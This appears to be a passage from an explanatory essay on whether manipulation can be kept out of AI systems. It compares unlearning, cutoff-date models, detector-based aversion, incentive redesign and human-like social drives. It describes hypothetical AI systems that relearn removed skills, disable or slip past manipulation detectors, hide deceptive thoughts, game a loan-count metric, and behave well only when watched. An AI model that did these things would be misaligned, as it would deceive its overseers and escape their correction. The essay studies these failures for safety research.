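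A system learning to manipulate people has no set of rules for how a person will react to a sentence. If a customer buys, the system can't tell whether its message persuaded her or she would have bought anyway. Failed attempts also risk exposing the system, because angry customers complain and operators start to look at the messages. A language model would need much less practice than AlphaZero, which began with random moves, but its feedback would be far worse.

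AlphaZero's algorithm could learn different games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each one, so the network that had mastered chess could not play Go. People chose each new game, wrote down its rules and started the training. The system in Byrnes's argument would have to notice by itself that a skill is missing and arrange its own practice.

### Models whose reading stops at a date

Another way to withhold a skill is to train a model only on old text. A model trained only on text from before 1931 can't have read a computer program, so researchers can test whether it can learn programming anyway. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents such a model, which has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before that year.

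Levine and colleagues gave a series of models trained on old text a few Python functions as examples, then tested them on HumanEval, the coding test that Kum and colleagues used after deleting weights. A problem counted as solved if at least one of 100 attempts worked. The models solved some problems, but every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understood inverse functions. It may have, though with 100 attempts a model could also find a one-character change by luck.

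This only weakly supports the idea that general ability readily produces new skills. The models had language, arithmetic and worked examples, but still wrote only trivial programs. However, performance did improve slowly with model size, and the models had little chance to learn, because they could not run their programs to see what went wrong and their weights were never trained on Python. Scanning software had also garbled much of the old text they were trained on. In separate experiments, models trained on text from conventional scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

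Keeping later knowledge out was also difficult. Facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War got into the 13-billion-parameter model, presumably through misdated documents or modern introductions to old books. The researchers then used present-day language models to help train it for conversation, and an earlier version answered in the style of internet lists after this training.

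Such leaks would make a real discovery hard to interpret. Levine and colleagues cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. They suggest similar tests with the helicopter and the photocopier, but report no results. If a model did produce one of these ideas, researchers would have to rule out that it had read about it. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) uses 2,344 historical events to look for leaks, and treats a correct answer about an event after the cutoff as a sign of one. That rule is sensible for an election result, which nobody can deduce in advance, but it would also classify a genuine rediscovery of a scientific idea as a leak.

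In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues avoid the need for old text by turning landmark discoveries into puzzles that leave out their technical terms. But a model that has read about a discovery may recognise it even when those terms are missing, so solving the puzzle doesn't show that the model could have made the discovery without reading about it.

None of these experiments took a skill away from a capable system and then gave the system tools, time and a reason to get it back. AlphaZero learned from feedback without any wider knowledge to draw on, and the models trained on old books had some knowledge but no feedback. A direct test could use a harmless skill such as double-entry bookkeeping. Researchers would train one agent on ordinary data and another on data without any bookkeeping. Both agents would run simulated shops for several weeks, and could keep notes, write programs and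 train small models. The researchers would measure how long the second agent took to match the first at keeping accounts. A third agent, also trained without bookkeeping but given work that doesn't need it, would show how much the incentive matters.

### What a guarantee of unlearning covers

Some unlearning methods come with a mathematical guarantee. Researchers developed these methods for privacy, for example so that a patient could withdraw her medical records from a model's training data. The guarantee concerns how closely the model after unlearning matches one retrained from scratch without the records.

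Training involves chance, starting with the random initial weights, so the comparison is between probabilities. Let $D$ be all the training data, $F$ the part to forget, $A$ the training procedure and $U$ the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is *exact* if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr\bigl[U(A(D), F) \in S\bigr] = \Pr\bigl[A(D \setminus F) \in S\bigr],$$

where $D \setminus F$ is the data without the forgotten part. Nobody could then tell from the final model whether it had gone through unlearning or had never seen the records. *Inexact* methods only approximate this, usually in return for less computation or a more useful model.

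This is what the patient wants, because her records no longer affect the model. Someone worried about a capability needs a different guarantee, because exact unlearning only makes the model as capable as one retrained without $F$, which may still be very capable. Suppose a system persuades 80 of 100 customers, and a system retrained without any sales manuals persuades 76. Exact unlearning of the manuals would fully meet its guarantee, but the first system would still persuade 76 customers.

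City 50337 is an even clearer case. Suppose a training set contains all the distances and one sentence saying that the city is Paris. Exactly unlearning that sentence would produce the same kind of model as training on the distances alone. Treutlein and colleagues trained models on only the distances, and those models named the right city more than half the time.

Shumailov and colleagues point out that no unlearning method can remove data more thoroughly than never training on it. If a prompt can restore the knowledge in a model that never saw the data, it can also do so after any form of unlearning. Deeb and Roger proposed a stricter standard, under which the final weights must contain no information about the fact itself, whether from direct statements or from indirect evidence. To meet it for City 50337, developers would have to remove the influence of the distances too.

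Developers could try to extend the guarantee by adding to $F$ every document that could help a model work out the skill. But they would first have to identify those documents, and it is often hard to foresee what a model can derive from harmless knowledge.

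## Could the system be made not to want the capability back?

Byrnes thought that changing what a system wants was "more promising, or at least less unpromising" than disabling a module or hiding the existence of people. Here, a system *wants* something if it tends to choose plans that bring it about, whether or not it has feelings. Byrnes had a rough plan for changing what a system wants, but he could see no way to stop a general learner from rebuilding a module, and he didn't know what useful work a system could do if it had never heard of people.

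### A detector and an aversion

Programmers label examples of manipulation and of honest dealing, then use them to train a classifier, the *detector*, which monitors the system. The detector responds when the system manipulates someone, thinks about doing so, or thinks about thinking about it. Its signal makes the current thought aversive, so the system drops the thought and turns to something else. Byrnes compares the signal to the brief pause in dopamine release that typically happens when something turns out worse than expected.

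Suppose a system that collects unpaid bills considers inventing a court case to frighten a customer. The detector responds, the idea loses its appeal, and the system offers the customer a payment plan instead.

Byrnes later used the example of a hot stove to explain how such signals could produce more than a reflex. Someone who has burned her hand dislikes the thought of touching the stove. She also knows that she is more likely to touch it if she wants to, so the thought of wanting to touch it becomes unpleasant too, and she now has a preference about her own desires. A system that learned the same way might come to prefer not to want to manipulate people.

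Such a preference would also affect what the system can do, because agents practise what they want to be good at. In the earlier contract example, deleting the module only set the system back the 100 hours it took to relearn a skill that saved 2 hours per contract. If the system is averse to manipulation and counts each instance as being as bad as 3 lost hours, using the skill leaves it the equivalent of 1 hour worse off per contract, so the skill isn't worth relearning however many contracts there are.

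However, a language model has probably learned to persuade people before anyone attaches a detector. The aversion would then have to stop the model from ever using a skill it already has.

Byrnes also hoped that the system would use its intelligence to help its designers. A system that strongly wants to be honest, and endorses that desire on reflection, might search its own plans for hidden deception and look for clearer ways to explain them to its supervisors.

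### What a learned detector gets wrong

Byrnes thought programmers could build a detector that mostly works. He called building one that always works "really hard and maybe impossible", because the only method he knew, learning from labelled examples, comes with no guarantee.

The system may also have a reason to disable the detector if the aversion interferes with its other goals. Byrnes suggested a second detector for thoughts of sabotage. It would presumably have the same weakness as the first, since programmers would also train it on examples.

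Most available examples of deception show other people. Programmers can label a video in which Alice deceives Bob, but they want the system to dislike its own deceptions. If it dislikes deception by anyone, it has a reason to control people so that they stop lying, which Byrnes considers extremely dangerous. The programmers could instead let the system act and label what it does. But its actions might do harm, and the programmers can only label the lies they notice, so the system may learn to avoid getting caught instead of learning not to lie.

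A detector also has to handle cases unlike any of its examples. Byrnes suggested that the system should reject a plan if the detector's output is uncertain, and do nothing if no clearly acceptable plan is left. A very cautious setting could stop the system from doing anything useful. He expected that developers would then relax the setting until the system did useful work, and he was unsure whether enough caution would remain to keep it safe.

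### The nearest unblocked strategy

Developers could respond to each failure by adding another prohibition. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on a reference site where Yudkowsky wrote about AI alignment, explains why this may not work. If a system searches for the best way to reach a goal, and developers penalise the way it finds, its next choice may be the most similar one that avoids the penalty. In symbols, the score of a strategy $x$ changes from $U_i(x)$ to

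$$U_{i+1}(x) = U_i(x) - P_i(x),$$

where $P_i(x)$ is a large penalty if $x$ is on the list of banned strategies and zero otherwise. Everything not on the list keeps its old score.

Suppose a library has 1,000 books out on loan and scores a new program by the number of loans in a 30-day month. The staff hope the program will recommend books people like, which might bring 1,200 loans. Instead it renews every book every night, and because each renewal counts as a loan, it reaches 30,000. The staff ban renewing a book within a week of its last renewal, so the program renews each book every eighth day and still records about 3,750 loans. When they ban renewals altogether, it records each book as returned and lends it to someone else at the same address.

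*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out that a behaviour the developers want to ban was probably a very good way to reach the system's goal, or the system would not have tried it. A close variant will often be nearly as good.

This problem does not arise in every domain. In noughts and crosses, a programmer can forbid the centre square and check that no other square is almost equivalent. In chess, the rules define winning exactly, so the programmer need not keep adding bans on bad play. Manipulation has neither advantage, because there are countless ways to influence a person and nobody has a precise definition of the unacceptable ones. Arbital compares this with the word "poisonous", which is simple to use even though it covers an extremely complicated set of molecules. A detector trained on a few thousand labelled conversations may miss many kinds of manipulation.

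Disabling a module is the same kind of ban. It blocks one way of getting a result that still serves the system's goals, and relearning the skill may be the nearest way left. A detector blocks much more, because it can recognise variants that nobody listed, but the system can still use the ones it misses.

Arbital recommends that a system choose only among kinds of plan that people have approved, rather than among all plans except the banned ones. Byrnes proposed something similar, a detector for whether a plan resembles what an ethical person might plausibly do, but he did not think it would be enough by itself. He also warned against adding up the scores of several safety detectors, since an enormous score on one could then outweigh terrible scores on most of the others.

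A critic of the entry replied that sensible developers would never build a system to maximise an explicit goal and then add penalties for bad solutions. He saw the problem as a reason to reject such designs, and thought that advanced systems might not pursue explicit goals. The entry's author expected that any relevant advanced system would search a large range of options for the one that maximises something, even if it was designed around human approval. They agreed that adding penalties one by one was hopeless, but disagreed about how many designs have this problem.

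### When the warnings stop

In his 2021 exchange with Tallinn, Yudkowsky objected to training a system against bad thoughts. He expected this training to generalise shallowly and remove only the thoughts the developers could detect, while other training made the system better at imaginative planning. The remaining bad thoughts would be undetectable, and the developers would have lost the signs that might have warned them.

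Suppose 100 lines of thought lead a system to manipulate people, and the detector recognises 90 of them. If training removes those 90, the detector stops responding, and the operators may conclude that they have solved the problem although the other ten remain. Lee and colleagues found a similar problem with skills, though they did not test motives. A network's answers could match those of a network without the skill even when some of the skill remained.

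In *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), Soares argued that even a very good detector of deceptive thoughts may not be enough. If deceiving its operators would help a system reach its goals, that is a fact about the world, and a general learner is good at discovering and using such facts. It may do so by combining ways of thinking that are harmless separately. *Truth and advantage* gives the simpler case of an AI trained not to think that the Earth is round. It will probably find evidence of the Earth's shape anyway, unless its developers limit it so severely that it could never invent trigonometry or telescopes.

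Byrnes answered that this assumes the system would be intelligent in pursuing its goal but stupid in acting on its aversion to deception. If the system also strongly wants to be honest, it will use its general ability to protect its honesty too. A critic doubted that training would produce such a desire, because "do not deceive" rules out a vast range of conduct and simple detectors recognise only parts of it, whereas an engineering goal specifies one result. The system might therefore treat its aversions as obstacles to get around rather than values to keep.

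Byrnes did not see why the engineering goal must win. Two aims can remain in balance, for example if an agent divides 10 hours between them and scores

$$\log A + \log B, \qquad A + B = 10,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the hours spent on each. Since $\log A + \log B = \log(AB)$, the best choice is 5 hours each, which makes the product 25. With 9 hours and 1 hour it is only 9. An agent with this score will never neglect one aim completely. The example shows that a stable balance is possible, but not that training with a detector would produce one.

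He did accept that rewards may be better than punishments at producing desires a system endorses. If deception is unpleasant for the system, checking a plan for deception may be too, so the system may avoid checking. People similarly avoid looking for flaws in a plan when they would hate to find any. Rewarding the system for acting honestly might reduce this problem.

### Removing the advantage

Soares described two possible solutions. One is to ensure that the system never combines its thoughts in a way that lets it discover and exploit the advantage of deception. He thought this would require a far better understanding of the system's workings than people have. The other is to remove the advantage, so that a system that considered deceiving its operators would correctly decide against it.

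An alignment researcher who replied to Byrnes in 2021 was trying to reduce the system's motive for manipulation, ideally to nothing, by changing its surroundings, its reward function or other parts of the design without changing the learner. The researcher added that mainstream machine-learning research almost never considers such changes.

One earlier example is Drexler's proposal to score advice only on its result if the client follows it. Developers could combine this with a lottery. Suppose a system recommends repairs for the boilers in 500 flats. If its score depends on how many recommendations the manager approves, it gains by persuading her. If a lottery decides which repairs the engineers carry out, and the system is scored on thermometer readings from those flats in winter, persuading her no longer helps. The lottery also prevents the system from raising its average score by discouraging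 repairs that are likely to go badly.

To remove the incentive to manipulate people, designers have to find every way manipulation could still help the system succeed, but they don't have to detect manipulative thoughts or find where the system might store a new skill. A heating system, for instance, might persuade tenants to put their thermometers next to the radiator. Designers can perhaps remove all such opportunities from a narrow task, which has few of them, but a general assistant deals with people all day and often succeeds by changing what they do.

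### Human-like social drives

Byrnes later looked for better motives in human nature. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he imagines researchers asking him what rewards to give an AI they have built, which learns much as a human brain does and ruthlessly pursues its rewards. If the reward depends on people liking its answers, he expects it to try to convince them, whether or not it is right. If the reward depends on people being pleased in the long run, he fears it would try to take power and brainwash them.

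He proposes two rewards modelled on human drives. *Sympathy Reward* makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that she is suffering. By itself, this could lead a powerful AI to force pleasure on people. *Approval Reward* works the same way when the friend is thinking about the agent. He argues that in people it develops into pride in being honest or helpful, and respect for what others want. He would leave out the human drives to enjoy an enemy's suffering and to pick fights.

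In his notes, he argues both for and against the idea. People may behave well partly because they can imagine being caught, and a very capable AI might find plans that would be practically impossible to catch. But he says he worries about lying even when the other person would hardly mind, and doesn't worry much about annoying someone with an opinion he is sure of. He concludes that pride in honesty can survive a great imbalance of power, but only if designers set up the motives correctly.

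Another danger is that the AI follows social norms while gradually shifting them towards what it wants. An AI that cares about acting well might notice this and stop. Byrnes no longer thinks the problem is unsolvable in principle, but nobody knows how strong each drive would have to be.

The source of the pride also matters. In Byrnes's example, a man may become a proud wine expert because people he admires love wine, or because he loved it himself from the start. An AI that learns its values only from a supervisor's approval might learn to seem honest, since the supervisor also approves of lies she fails to notice. Byrnes therefore prefers to start from a dislike of confusion, which might grow into pride in understanding things and explaining them truthfully. He admits this is a very convoluted way to make an AI honest.

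His argument about the disabled module applies here too. An AI with sympathy might still use general reasoning to build a separate model of people, and so learn to predict them without feeling sympathy.

### What each approach needs

| Approach | What designers have to get right | What a mistake could allow |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling the module | Find everything that carries the skill and keep the system from relearning it | The system relearns the skill if it is useful |
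| Detector and aversion | Recognise manipulation in unfamiliar forms and protect the detector | The system uses forms that the detector misses |
| Changed incentives | Remove every way in which manipulation would help, including on new tasks | The system manipulates people where it still helps |
| Social drives | Balance the drives and keep them stable as the system gains power | A system that understands people well disregards their interests |

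Disabling a module requires the designers to know the most about the network, whereas the motivational approaches can leave the skill in place. Social drives may even require the skill, because an AI has to understand people's feelings to care about them. If those drives fail, the AI still has the skill and doesn't need to relearn it.

Designers can test whether a capability was removed by measuring how hard it is for the system to relearn it. They have no equally direct test of motives, because a system that dislikes manipulation and one that avoids it only because it expects to be caught may behave the same way whenever their operators are watching.
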